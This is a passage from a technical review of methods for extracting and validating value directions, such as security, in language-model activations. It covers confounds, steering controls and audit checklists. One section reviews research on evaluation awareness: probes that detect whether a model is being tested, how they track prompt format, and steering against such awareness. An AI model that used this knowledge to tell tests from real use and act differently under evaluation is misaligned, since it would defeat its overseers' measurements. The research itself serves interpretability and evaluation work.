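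**A confound that only the target has.** The method depends on the other concepts' texts varying along the confound too. Suppose they don't, and the target's average lies a distance *m* from all the others along the confound's direction *w*, where the target's own texts have an extra variance of σ². Leaving out noise, the formula gives

$$w^\top A_t w = \sigma^2 + m^2\left[\left(1-\tfrac{1}{C}\right)^2 - \frac{r}{C^2}\right]$$

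With ten concepts and *r* = 1, this score is σ² + 0.8*m*². The value's direction gets a score of the same form, because it also separates the target from the rest. If the confound shifts the activations further than the value does, its direction scores higher, and the eigenvectors align more closely with it. Raising *r* doesn't help, because it penalises both directions in the same way.

The table shows the size of the difference in the 90/10 example, where 90% of the security texts are digital, assuming there are nine other values. It gives the cosine with *u* when the researcher keeps one direction.

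| Digital share of the other nine values' texts | No projection | *r* = 1 | *r* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 0% | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The projection removes the confound when the other values' texts vary in topic, but makes the vector slightly worse when none of those texts are about digital topics. Texts written by a language model could easily have this gap. If GPT-4o mentions passwords only when asked to write about security, the other values' texts can't be used to identify passwords as context. Adding texts on digital topics to the other values' sets fixes this, and is much less work than rewriting the security texts.

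In the main experiments, the method beat six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of three models and four sets of concepts. On AxBench, its scores were 75–151% higher than those of the ordinary difference in means. Adding the projection to the ordinary difference in means raised scores by 0.28 to 0.36 points, so the gain doesn't come only from the grand mean. In a blind study, 23 people rated 296 responses and ranked five of the methods, including no steering, in the same order as the model judge.

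One AxBench concept was programming with dates. The top words for the ordinary difference-in-means vector under the logit lens were "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests". After the projection, the top words were fragments of code for handling dates and times.

Xenos and colleagues chose *k* and *r* separately for each concept by how well the vectors steered. The chosen *r* ranged from 0 to 300, with no obvious pattern. A single setting (*k* = 32, *r* = 1) still beat the other methods in 10 of the 12 combinations, but tuning per concept added 0.14 to 0.19 points on AxBench. Because a confounded vector can also steer well, tuning a value vector on texts in which the suspected context points the other way would be safer.

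Five to ten other concepts gave most of the benefit, so ten values should be enough. But the texts for neighbouring values, such as security, conformity and tradition, all spread along any direction those values legitimately share. The method counts that spread against the direction, so the resulting vector may represent only what is specific to security and omit what it shares with its neighbours. A researcher who wants the whole value could compare it with values from the other side of the circle of values instead of its neighbours.

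### With only the two original sets

Hiramatsu and colleagues use no labels beyond the original two. Their four-stage method, steering vector dissection, splits a difference-in-means vector into components, and the user decides which ones to keep.

The pairing method records the activation at every token of the positive and negative responses. Within each batch, it pairs each positive activation with the most similar negative one and takes their difference. Similar activations often come from similar tokens, so this should cancel the token's contribution and leave the difference in surrounding context. Several positive activations can be paired with the same negative one, so the average of these differences isn't exactly the usual difference in means.

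They train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This small network learns a set of directions and approximates each input as a sum of a few of them. Autoencoders for ordinary activations often learn thousands of directions, but this one learns only 16 and uses four per difference on average. It doesn't centre the data and uses only positive weights, so it represents each difference as a plain sum of components.

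**Interpretation.** They steer the model with each component on ten general instructions. GPT-5.4 compares the results with the unsteered responses and describes what changed.

Judge models discard components whose descriptions are irrelevant to the positive texts or don't match the steered responses to another 128 instructions. They then vote on which remaining components are distinct.

In one test, the positive texts were questions and answers about biomedical research and the negative texts were general instructions. Between two and four of the 16 components survived, depending on the model and layer. For Qwen2.5-7B at layer 20, the four that survived represented cell signalling, medical treatment, references to research studies, and diseases. A vector that someone might have called "biomedical" therefore included a tendency to cite studies. One component in Llama-3.1-8B mostly made the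 model use the word "patients".

Hiramatsu and colleagues also measured how consistent each vector's effects were. They had a judge name the main concept that steering introduced into each of 128 responses, then computed the average similarity of these descriptions. For the biomedical data, the average was 0.14 to 0.21 with the difference in means and 0.33 to 0.46 with the autoencoder's components. The filter accounts for part of this gain, because randomly chosen difference vectors also became more consistent after filtering, but the components were more consistent still in most settings. In a separate safety-related test, projecting one component out of a composite vector changed the model's behaviour in the way the component's description suggested, though mainly at the earlier of the two layers.

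The components are not unique. When Hiramatsu and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with a singular value decomposition, consistency was about the same but the descriptions differed. At layer 15 of Llama, the autoencoder found two biomedical components, while the decomposition found five components, on topics including climate change, neural networks and mental health. The autoencoder's results also depend on its starting point, the sample and the number of directions, although the concepts were broadly similar across repeated runs.

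The method also needs a lot of data and many calls to a judge. Hiramatsu and colleagues sampled 8,192 prompts and responses for each set, while ConVA used 100 texts per set. Judges name the components, check the names and score the results, and no human ratings confirm these judgments.

Projecting out an unwanted component also removes any part of the value that overlaps with it. Since the autoencoder represents each difference as a sum of components, a researcher could instead add up the average contributions of all the components except the unwanted one. This keeps the overlapping part of the value but loses whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

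Suppose a security vector splits into components for passwords, locks and alarms, warnings, and reassurance. The judge can describe how each component changes a text, but can't determine whether it belongs to the value of security. The password component is probably context. The warning component could reflect a style of writing or part of caring about safety, and Schwartz's definition doesn't settle which. The researcher has to decide which components to keep, preferably before seeing which resulting vector steers best.

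## Testing whether the direction follows the value

Researchers need evidence that a direction represents the value, whatever method produced it. A test provides that evidence only if a direction for the topic would give a different result, and several popular tests don't meet this condition. It makes sense to start with tests that take little effort because they need only the texts or the model's activations, and to try steering and scoring free text only after a direction has passed them.

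### Word counts and decoded words

The test that takes the least compute is to train a classifier on word counts, without using the language model, and evaluate it on the same test texts as the direction. If the classifier does equally well, those texts can't show that the direction represents anything beyond vocabulary. ConVA's word audit compared only the most frequent words, while a classifier uses all of them and provides a baseline score to compare with the direction's.

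*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) made this comparison for ten emotions. The word-count classifier was 54.6% accurate and the best activation probe 63.6%, against 10% for guessing. Words alone therefore accounted for over four-fifths of the probe's gain over guessing. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), counts of words and word pairs ranked toxic or safeguard-evading texts above ordinary ones 90–98% of the time. They did worse on sentiment, where phrases like "not bad" matter. Such counts will probably also do better on texts that name a value than on texts that only show it in someone's conduct.

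A high word-count score doesn't prove that the direction relies on words, so the researcher needs to test it on texts with misleading wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 such queries to test probes for the capabilities a model needs to answer a request. The probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for three classifiers that saw only the text.

The logit lens, which shows the tokens a vector promotes, takes almost as little effort. In work by Sofroniew and colleagues, the vector for "desperate" promoted "urgent" and "bankrupt", and the vector for "sad" promoted "grief" and "tears". If a security vector promotes "password" and "bank", the researcher should suspect that it represents the topic rather than the value.

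However, an incoherent list is not evidence against a vector. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, extracted difference-in-means vectors for 12 tasks, such as giving antonyms or past tenses, in six models. Even vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy produced incoherent lists when decoded. A vector with a sensible list may still contain a confound such as format, which has no characteristic vocabulary and so may not show up among the words the vector promotes most.

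### Accuracy in contexts absent from training

A confounded direction can be more accurate than the true one on new texts from the same source. In the 90/10 example, 90% of the security texts and 10% of the opposing texts are about digital matters. The table shows the chance that a random security text scores higher than a random opposing one, for the confounded vector 2*u* + 4*w* and for the true direction *u*.

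| Test texts | Confounded vector | True direction |
|---|---|---|
| Same 90/10 mix | 94% | 92% |
| All texts on one topic | 74% | 92% |
| Security texts about neighbours, opposing texts about digital matters | 1% | 92% |

On the original mix, the confounded vector scores higher than the true one because the topic helps to predict the label. On texts about a single topic, its score drops to 74%, which could still be mistaken for a weak success, and only the reversed texts make the fault obvious.

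*Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) applied the same idea to models' choices. It showed them examples in which a value always accompanied a superficial preference, then separated the two. Every model tended to follow the superficial preference. A researcher can test a direction the same way by reversing the context feature that seems most likely to have influenced it.

The clearest case of such a failure comes from research on evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model can tell that someone is testing it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reported a probe that ranked test prompts above ordinary ones 82% of the time. Random probes did so 52% of the time, a classifier using prompt length 58%, and one counting special characters 60%. The paper concluded that the probe had learned something meaningful, but the two classifiers check only for length and special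 characters, so the probe may have detected other formatting, such as a multiple-choice layout.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied the purpose and format of prompts separately. The usual training data contrasts benchmark questions with real chats, so Devbunova added conversational test prompts and had a language model rewrite real chat requests as benchmark questions. The table shows how often probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified each kind of prompt as a test.

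| Prompts | Trained on the usual contrast | Trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real chat requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe tracked format almost perfectly but barely tracked purpose. Devbunova had matched length in the training data, so length doesn't explain this result. Tone doesn't explain it either, because the probe still classified nearly all the chats as chats after they were rewritten in formal language with the same layout.

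Training on all four kinds fixed these errors, but the test prompts came from the same four sources as the training prompts. The conversational test prompts were opening lines from a dialogue dataset, so the probe may have learned to recognize that dataset instead of the purpose. A stricter test would leave one whole source out of training and test on it. This is also the right test for a value direction extracted from several kinds of text.

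**Model size.** A format test has to be repeated for each model. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six small models whether prompts came from a test, and why, and had a judge model sort the reasons. They then tried to change the answers on 200 prompts that the models had confidently called tests, either by steering against an evaluation-awareness vector or by rewriting the prompts to look like ordinary requests.

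| Model | Reasons citing format or artificial-looking content | Answers changed by steering | Answers changed by rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 96.0% | 17.5% | 46.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 90.0% | 23.5% | 59.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.0% | 15.5% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.5% | 25.5% | 39.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 39.0% | 40.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 60.0% | 41.0% | 48.0% |

The larger models gave superficial reasons less often, and steering affected them more. Tracing the answers back to the prompt showed that the larger model's answers also depended less on a small number of words. The most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal in Phi-3 Mini, compared with about 45% in Phi-3 Medium.

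This suggests that the same method produces a direction that depends more on format in a small model than in a larger one. The evidence is indirect, because Singh and Chaudhary didn't test the vector itself on reformatted prompts, and a model's stated reasons may not match its computation. But a researcher who has checked a security direction in a 12-billion-parameter model shouldn't assume that the method would produce an equally good one in a 1-billion-parameter model.

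Testing a value direction on a new dataset helps rule out a suspected confound only if the confound differs in that dataset. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) trained value probes on questions from one website and tested them on questions from another, where their F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell by only 0.04. Both sets of questions were about climate change, so the test gives little evidence about whether the probes would work on other topics.

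*BACH-V* (2026) varied the context more by testing value probes on abstract descriptions, concrete events and decisions. Each value's texts scored higher on the matching probe than on the others. This rules out a component shared by every probe, such as obedience or a positive tone, as the explanation, but each value's typical topics could still explain it. For example, security texts that mention passwords would also score higher on the security probe if that probe actually detected digital topics.

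Testing on several datasets also guards against a lucky result. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested contrastive directions on four benchmarks. One direction scored 0.931 on a single benchmark, but the median scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.56, and guessing would score 0.5.

*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) describes a probe that passed this kind of test. A probe for grammatical sentences might only detect how probable a sentence is, so the researchers altered the test sentences to make probability favour the wrong answer. The probe's accuracy fell by at most 3.19 percentage points in any model.

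### Small edits that change the meaning

The researcher can also keep the context fixed and change one detail that alters the meaning. Sofroniew and colleagues did this by varying the number in templates such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", where X ranged from a safe dose to a dangerous one. They read the emotion vectors at the colon after "Assistant", just before Claude's reply, and the readings changed with the dose.

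The topic, grammar, format and almost all of the wording stayed the same, so none of them can explain the change. The size of the number still could explain it, so the researcher also needs sentences in which a larger number is safer.

A test for security might use a pair of sentences in which Maria accepted a job with either a 5% or an 80% chance of ending within a year. A mirrored pair would give the job a 95% or a 20% chance of lasting the year. A direction for security should score the 5% and 95% versions higher. A direction for work or money should score both versions in a pair nearly the same, and one that responds to large numbers should score the 80% and 95% versions higher.

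These sentences differ in how safe Maria's situation is as well as in how much she seems to value safety. A stricter pair keeps the situation fixed and changes only the last word, as in "Offered a permanent post and a six-week contract, Maria took the first" and the same sentence ending in "second". Reversing the order of the jobs in half of the pairs stops "first" from always meaning the secure choice.

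Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote 12 messages that suggested an emotion without naming it. In one, a user drinking tea and watching the rain asked for a book to read. The vector readings generally matched the intended emotion, which is evidence that they don't depend on the emotion's name. But every message also raised the reading for "loving", which Sofroniew and colleagues think fits Claude's tendency to reply with empathy. A reading taken just before a reply can therefore reflect the coming reply as well as the user's message. If a user describes a reckless plan, a high reading for security might come from the caution the model is about to express.

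Small edits require few texts and no steering, and they are the best low-effort test of whether the direction follows the topic instead of the value. They cover only the situations the researcher thinks of, so they don't replace testing in new contexts.

### Reading a direction and steering with it

A direction can pass every reading test and still not control behaviour. Walsh and Barkett (*Representation Without Control*, 2026) studied the realization effect, a finding from behavioural economics that people take more risks after a paper loss than after a settled one. They extracted a difference-in-means direction for settled versus open outcomes from 756 matched pairs of prompts, at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B. They then checked how often the settled prompt in a pair scored higher along this direction than the open one.

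| Prompts | Pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 756 | 89.2% |
| Validation pairs | 756 | 91.1% |
| New pairs written by another model | 28 | 92.9% |
| Pairs that ask for a bet or investment | 324 | 80.6% |
| New pairs that ask for a bet or investment | 12 | 75.0% |

The direction generalized well as a readout, though less well to prompts that asked for a decision. Walsh and Barkett then steered with it on 648 of those prompts, in which the model had to choose a bet of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and rate its appetite for risk from 1 to 5. The median change in both answers was zero at all five steering strengths. The average bet rose by 7 to 15 francs whether they added or subtracted the direction, so this small increase didn't depend on what the direction represents.

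Prompts that scored one standard deviation higher on the direction drew bets about 84 francs larger, but this correlation alone would have been misleading because the context affected both the score and the bet. When Walsh and Barkett controlled for features of the prompts, such as subject and the amounts of money mentioned, the difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer statistically significant.

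The readout may be correct even though steering failed. The model may represent whether a loss is settled without using that information to choose a bet, especially since the models in the study didn't reproduce the human effect from prompts alone. Steering at other layers or tokens might also work better. Walsh and Barkett detected no effect of steering on the model's bets, but steering with a similar direction had a slight effect when they asked the model to label each outcome. The share labelled "realized" rose from 14% to 20% when they steered one way and fell to 12% when they steered the other way.

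Other work has also found that a direction that separates examples well may not steer well. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, trained probes to predict the next type of event in a story. In a pilot, steering with the probe direction controlled the story in OLMo but not in Gemma, even though Gemma's probes were the most accurate of the four models studied. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between how far apart a vector's positive and negative examples were and how well it steered. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, the direction that separated the examples best reached a steering score of only 0.156, while an average of probes from different conflicts exceeded 0.65 in six of eight cases.

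Reading and steering results can also agree. Sofroniew and colleagues measured how strongly the reading from each emotion vector correlated with Claude's preferences among 64 activities, then steered with 35 of those vectors. The size of each vector's steering effect closely followed its original correlation (*r* = 0.85). Agreement isn't guaranteed, so an auditor who only reads values needs good results on the reading tests, and anyone who wants to change behaviour also has to test steering.

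### Random directions of equal size

Adding any large vector to the activations can change what a model writes, so researchers compare a steering vector with random vectors of the same length. *SteerCheck* (2026) calls this comparison the standard evidence that a vector is specific to a concept, but argues that it is weak.

Comparing an extracted direction with a random one can rule out general disturbance as the cause of an effect, but it can't show which concept caused the effect. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has a typical cosine of 1/64 with any given direction, so it contains almost none of the value or the topic. A pure topic vector would therefore outperform it as easily as a pure value vector would.

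One random vector isn't enough for comparison. *GEMS* (2026) built vectors for moral outlooks such as utilitarianism and measured how often they made related words more likely. The real vectors did so about 77% of the time on average. Random vectors averaged about 48%, but individual results ranged from 10% to 76%, so a single random vector could have looked about as good as a real one or far worse than chance.

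*How Far Can You Steer?* used three kinds of control for 109 combinations of model, behaviour and steering strength:

- random vectors of equal length
- vectors from the same texts with the positive and negative labels shuffled within pairs
- random vectors scaled to disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did

The real vectors raised the probability of the target answer by 0.124 on average, while all three controls averaged close to zero.

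Shuffled labels need care. Suppose each pair's difference consists of a shared part *D*, which includes both the value and any consistent confound, and noise of typical length *E*. Flipping a random half of the differences leaves a small remnant of *D*, but the noise shrinks at the same rate as the number of pairs grows. After the researcher rescales the shuffled vector to full length, its typical cosine with *D* is about

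$$\pm\frac{\lVert D\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert D\rVert^2 + E^2}}$$

If *D* and the noise are equally long, the cosine similarity between a shuffled vector and *D* is 0.71 or −0.71, however many pairs there are. Each shuffled vector may steer strongly, but the average effect over many shuffles is near zero because the signs cancel, so the researcher should look at the spread of the results. SteerCheck also found that shuffled vectors can keep much of the original direction.

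A more useful control tests a specific rival explanation. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) steered a model towards explaining things by analogy. Its vector raised the quality score from about 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors left it unchanged. But the vector might just have made the text simpler, so the researchers also applied it to creative writing prompts. The texts became longer and used more analogies, which counts against that explanation. For a security vector, the rival explanation to test is that the vector tracks the topic. Xenos and colleagues tested for this by planting a topic confound in their data.

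### Steering on tasks the model already does well

Steering can appear to repair a model when it only pushes the model towards a particular answer. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, by Yuan and Vlachos, gives an example of this and an audit that detects it.

The task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first or contradicts it. For example, "Bob is a friend of Alice" follows from "Alice is a friend of Bob", while "Alice is married to Alice" contradicts "Alice is married to Bob". Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered "entailment" almost every time, so it was nearly perfect on rules where that was correct and got every contradiction wrong.

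Yuan and Vlachos built the vector from the difference between successes and failures on contradiction items alone, so it captured a preference for the label "contradiction". Adding the vector raised accuracy on contradictions from zero to 100%. It had no side effects on the other rules, but only because the researchers applied it just to the rules the model was failing.

Their audit, cross-rule transfer, removes this protection:

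1. **Find what the model already does well.** Test the unsteered model on related rules and keep those where it is at least 95% accurate.
2. **Steer on all of them.** Apply the vector to every item, without using knowledge of which items need it.
3. **Measure the damage.** Record the loss in accuracy and count the wrong answers that use the label the vector was meant to promote.
4. **Classify the result.** If accuracy stays at 95% or more, the repair may be general. If it collapses and most errors use the promoted label, the vector is overriding the answer.

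On 500 items from the rules the model knew, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% as false "contradiction" answers rose from 2 to 298. A real improvement in reasoning would not have reduced accuracy on these items.

Tests on unrelated tasks miss this fault because those tasks don't use the same answers. A quiz about capital cities never calls for the word "contradiction", so a push towards that word does no harm there. The audit uses related rules partly because they have the same two labels, so a push towards one label can affect the answers.

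Random vectors of equal length didn't change the answers, so the faulty vector passed that control. A vector built from shuffled labels appeared to repair the contradictions just as completely, because it still lay along the label direction. Steering only at the final label produced the full effect, while steering only during the model's written reasoning had none. Adding a constant to the label's output score matched the vector's accuracy on three other reasoning datasets.

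On one of those datasets, steering switched the model from answering "entailment" every time to answering "contradiction" every time, but accuracy stayed at 50%. Researchers should therefore report how often each answer occurs as well as accuracy.

The audit's result may depend on steering strength. Yuan and Vlachos used a strength of 1.5 and write that no strength fixed the contradictions without damaging the other rules. However, their table lists 100% accuracy on the source benchmark at strengths between 0.25 and 1.0. Even if the table is right, it wouldn't prove that steering repaired the reasoning, because a constant push towards one label can correct every answer if the model's scores already favoured that label slightly more on the contradictions than on the other rules. The audit is worth running at several strengths, with each result compared to the result of adding a constant to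 the label's score.

**Adapting the audit to values.** Many questions about values have no correct answer, but a researcher can use factual questions with the same answer format. Suppose "yes" favoured security in the training pairs. Steering should not turn correct answers of "no" into "yes" on simple questions of fact. (Reassigning answer letters checks for the same fault when the answers are letters.)

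The researcher can test for the topic in a similar way, by asking the model whether short passages are about computers or money. Without steering, the model's answers will usually be correct. If steering with the security vector makes it classify a passage about gardening as being about computers, the vector contains the topic.

### Open-ended behaviour

Testing with free text takes the most work, because people or judge models have to read the results. Braun notes that most evaluations of steering still use multiple choice. Free text is closer to how people use models. But a judge asked whether a reply shows concern for security may give high marks to any reply about passwords. The judge should score the value and the topic separately, without knowing which replies came from the steered model.

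Readability needs its own score too. *Sweep Less, Steer More* warns that strong steering often produces broken text, which a judge can mistake for the target behaviour. For example, a judge may mark nonsense as hallucination. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, one setting had an apparent success score of 0.276, although 98.3% of the outputs were repetition loops.

The direction used to steer a model also shouldn't be used to measure the effect of that steering. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) steered a 7-billion-parameter model with vectors for 53 mathematical concepts, then had the unsteered model read the resulting text. The vector's measurement of the text shifted as intended for 36 of the concepts, but the text named the concepts at most 0.01 times per 100 words, with or without steering. Steering with a vector can evidently change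 what the vector measures without making the concept visible to a reader.

Success on one subject is also only partial evidence of success on others. *How Far Can You Steer?* built vectors for sycophancy from questions about language technology and tested them on political questions, and vice versa. Steering worked in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases, but where the original effect was clear, the median vector kept only 46.5% of it on the new subject. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that transfer between tasks varied, and warns that using such vectors to read traits will be unreliable on data unlike the texts they were extracted from.

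Steering can have side effects that the chosen benchmarks don't detect. *How Far Can You Steer?* considered only steering strengths that kept losses on three standard benchmarks within a set margin, then chose the one with the largest effect on the target behaviour. With a margin of 3 percentage points, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems still fell by about 10 points on average, though most of the individual drops were too uncertain to confirm.

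### A checklist for a security direction

Suppose a researcher has extracted a security direction from texts written by a language model and suspects that it represents digital and financial topics. The table lists the tests in order of how much work they take. The researcher should write the test texts and decide what counts as passing before looking at any results.

| Test | If the direction captured the value | If it captured the topic |
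|---|---|---|
| **Word counts.** Compare the direction with a word-count classifier on texts where "safe", "bank" and similar words occur equally on both sides. | The direction clearly beats the classifier. | Both are close to guessing. |
| **Decoded words.** Apply the logit lens. | Words for safety and stability in several areas of life, or an incoherent list. | Words such as "password", "account" and "savings", or an incoherent list. |
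| **Reversed topics.** Score advice to keep the peace with neighbours against advice to make a reckless investment. | The advice about neighbours scores higher. | The investment advice scores higher. |
| **Small edits.** Change only whether Maria takes the permanent post or the six-week contract. | The permanent post scores higher, whichever job comes first. | The scores are almost equal. |
| **Random directions.** Steer with at least 20 random vectors of equal length. | The security vector has a larger effect. | The security vector also has a larger effect, so this test can't separate the two. |
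| **Known answers.** Ask whether passages about gardening, cooking and computers are about computers, while steering. | The answers stay correct. | The model starts to say that gardening and cooking passages are about computers. |
| **Open-ended advice.** Ask how to handle a quarrel with a neighbour, while steering. | The advice becomes more protective and stays on the subject. | The advice drifts towards passwords or savings without becoming more protective. |

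## When the value and its context cannot be separated

Better texts may be enough to fix a direction that fails these tests. But sometimes no set of texts can separate a value from its context, either because the two always occur together or because the context is part of what the value means. The direction can still be useful then, if its users know that it includes the context as well as the value.

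### Values that occur only in certain contexts

To estimate a treatment's effect on one kind of patient, statisticians need some patients of that kind who received it and some who didn't. They call this condition overlap. For a value direction, overlap means every context includes both texts that express the value and texts that don't. Without any overlap, the data can't separate the value from the topic. This happened in the earlier case, where every positive text was digital and no negative text was.

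In natural text, overlap often fails on only one side. For example, texts that express tradition nearly always mention a custom, a religion or a family, but many texts mention customs without endorsing them. Let *g* again be the value's average shift, *c* its extra shift in this context, and *b* the context's own shift.

| Available texts | Average activation |
|---|---|
| Express tradition, mention customs | *g* + *c* + *b* |
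| Don't express tradition, mention customs | *b* |
| Don't express tradition, don't mention customs | 0 |

Subtracting the second row from the first gives *g* + *c*, which doesn't contain *b*, so a researcher can still get a clean direction by comparing texts within the context. The researcher can't learn from the data how the model would represent the value in contexts where it never occurs, but this hardly matters to someone who monitors ordinary conversations.

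A researcher who needs to tell the value from its context can write the missing texts, such as a story about someone who reveres tradition in a colony too new to have any. The model has probably seen few texts like this in training, so their strangeness also shifts the activations. This is a confound if only the positive texts are strange. Making the negative texts equally strange removes it from the average difference, and the researcher can check the balance by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the two sets. Even then, the value may shift activations differently in strange texts than in ordinary ones, so the direction still needs to be tested on natural text.

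A value direction can also depend on the language of the texts it was extracted from. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, studied seven types of value in 16 languages and found that the models' value concepts were inconsistent across languages. A direction extracted from English texts therefore can't be assumed to represent the same value in other languages until it has been tested on them.

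### When context is part of the definition

Schwartz's definition of security includes one's own safety, which seems to cover protecting one's savings. A text about safe savings is therefore a legitimate example of security, although Jin and colleagues treat "digital" and "financial" as noise in the security texts.

Matched pairs keep the topic of money out of the vector, but financial safety can still make up too large a share of the examples. Suppose digital safety and safety among neighbours shift activations by the same amount, in directions with a cosine of 0.5. If half of the matched pairs are about each, the vector has a cosine of 0.87 with both shifts. If 80% are about digital safety, the vector's cosine with the shift for safety among neighbours falls to 0.65, even though the matched pairs have kept the topics out of the vector.

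The right share of texts from each context depends on the theory of values, and the model's activations can't determine which theory a researcher should use. *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (2012) divides Schwartz's circle into 19 values instead of ten and supports the division with data from 6,059 people in ten countries. It splits security into personal and societal security. A vector extracted only from texts about locks and savings covers part of the older theory's single security value, but it may cover most of personal security in the newer theory. The difference between oneself and society is then no longer context to average over, because it separates two values.

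Sometimes the context determines the label. In the NormBank pair about cooking on a boat, from the data that Gao and colleagues used, the two examples differ only in the person's role, but one is labeled "taboo" and the other "expected". Holding the role fixed too would remove the reason for the difference in labels.

Researchers need to define the value before they can control for context. They should write the definition down before collecting texts, with examples of what it includes, what it excludes and what remains doubtful. If they extract a separate direction for each part of the value and then average the directions with stated weights, other researchers can change the definition without starting again.

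### Security and self-direction in ConVA

Projecting a value out of its neighbour on Schwartz's circle also removes something the two values share. Personality traits raise the same problem. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that making the directions for the Big Five traits orthogonal to one another greatly weakened steering, so it changed only pairs with a cosine above 0.5.

Similarity between opposed values is harder to explain. When Jin and colleagues compared the ten ConVA vectors at layer 15 of Llama-2-7b-chat, values in the same broad group tended to have similar vectors, as Schwartz's theory predicts. But security and self-direction also had similar vectors, even though security belongs to conservation and self-direction to openness to change, two groups that Schwartz says people everywhere experience as conflicting.

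Jin and colleagues conclude that language models don't reproduce the human value system and that the models' understanding of values partly conflicts with ours. They warn that this could create unpredictable risks.

Another explanation is that ConVA's shared template and rewriting instruction added a common component to all ten vectors. Suppose each vector consists of the value's own shift, with length 1, and a shared part of length σ at right angles to it. If the two values' own shifts have a cosine of ρ, their vectors have a cosine of

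$$\frac{\rho + \sigma^2}{1 + \sigma^2}$$

With ρ = −0.3 and σ = 1, the result is 0.35, so two opposed values appear fairly similar. A shared part of 0.55 is enough to hide the opposition completely.

In this model, the shared part raises every pair's cosine without changing which pairs are most similar. It could make security and self-direction look alike, but no more alike than other equally opposed pairs. Any greater similarity would require something specific to the two values, such as stories about financial independence, which express both. ConVA's vectors are also probe weights, so their cosines can differ from those of the shifts.

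Several experiments could help decide between the explanations:

- **Different templates.** Write texts for both values with two unrelated templates. If the template causes the similarity, vectors from the same template will be close and vectors from different templates won't be.
- **A placebo.** Use the original template for something that isn't a basic value, such as preferring tea to coffee. If the result is just as close to security, the template is the likely cause.
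- **Subtracting the average.** Subtract the mean of the ten vectors from each one. If the results have equal lengths, their average cosine must be −1/9, so the benchmark for an unremarkable pair is about −0.11 instead of 0.
- **The model's own choices.** Ask questions that set security against independence, and check whether the model treats them as compatible. If it does, Jin and colleagues' explanation becomes more plausible.

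The overlap between value vectors from different contexts should be compared with the overlap for style and topic directions, not just random ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) measured how much the directions for a persona overlapped between medical and financial texts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random directions. But directions for writing style overlapped at 0.82 and directions for topic at 0.49, so the persona result is less remarkable than it looks when compared only with random directions.

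Data from people provide another benchmark. *ActTraitBench* (2026) infers the Big Five traits from decisions, and some of the traits remained correlated. People's questionnaire answers showed similar correlations, including −0.44 between extraversion and neuroticism, so at least part of the overlap seems natural. Correlations between people's values could be a similar benchmark for value vectors, although a correlation across people measures something different from a cosine between directions.

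The evidence doesn't yet favour Jin and colleagues' reading. Han and colleagues recovered the outline of Schwartz's broad groups from other texts, and the shared template is a simple explanation that nobody has ruled out. So although the ConVA vectors can still steer the model towards one value at a time, the similarities between them are, for now, weak evidence about how the model organizes values.

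### Values as a hierarchy

Two values can be close at one level of a hierarchy and distinct at the next. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim and colleagues trained a text-embedding model to reflect this. Seven language models voted on each text's place in the hierarchy, from the broadest category down. Training then moved texts closer together in the embedding space if they shared a branch and took the same side, for or against the value. A second stage used 274 shared concepts, such as helping others, to link Schwartz's values with moral foundations, duties and rights.

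The resulting similarities matched the hierarchy better than those of two other embedding models. The trained model could help researchers sort texts and decide how broadly to define a value. But it isn't evidence of how another language model represents values, because it was trained to match the hierarchy. Kim and colleagues also count low similarity between different values as a merit, which fits poorly with Schwartz's circle.

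Their prompting experiments are more informative about related values, because they involve no extracted vectors. Prompting for two similar values roughly added their effects, while prompting for opposed values produced a trade-off. When a prompt strongly favoured universalism and strongly opposed benevolence, the model's answers usually became close to neutral on benevolence. A judge model scored the answers and may have confused the two values. Still, the result suggests that promoting one value would have some effect on related values even if each vector represented only its own value.

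Kim and colleagues also prompted for the parts of a value, such as caring and dependability for benevolence. The effects broadly matched those of prompting for the value itself, which gives some support to building a broad direction from narrower ones.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Even a vector that steers perfectly may not be the direction the model uses to represent the value. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from an approximation that holds for weak steering:

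$$\text{scores} \approx \text{scores without steering} + \alpha J v$$

The matrix *J* describes how small changes in the activation change the model's token scores. If a direction *n* has no effect on the scores (*Jn* = 0), then *v* and *v* + *n* steer the model identically. Infinitely many vectors steer the same way as *v*, so we can't tell from the model's output which one is right.

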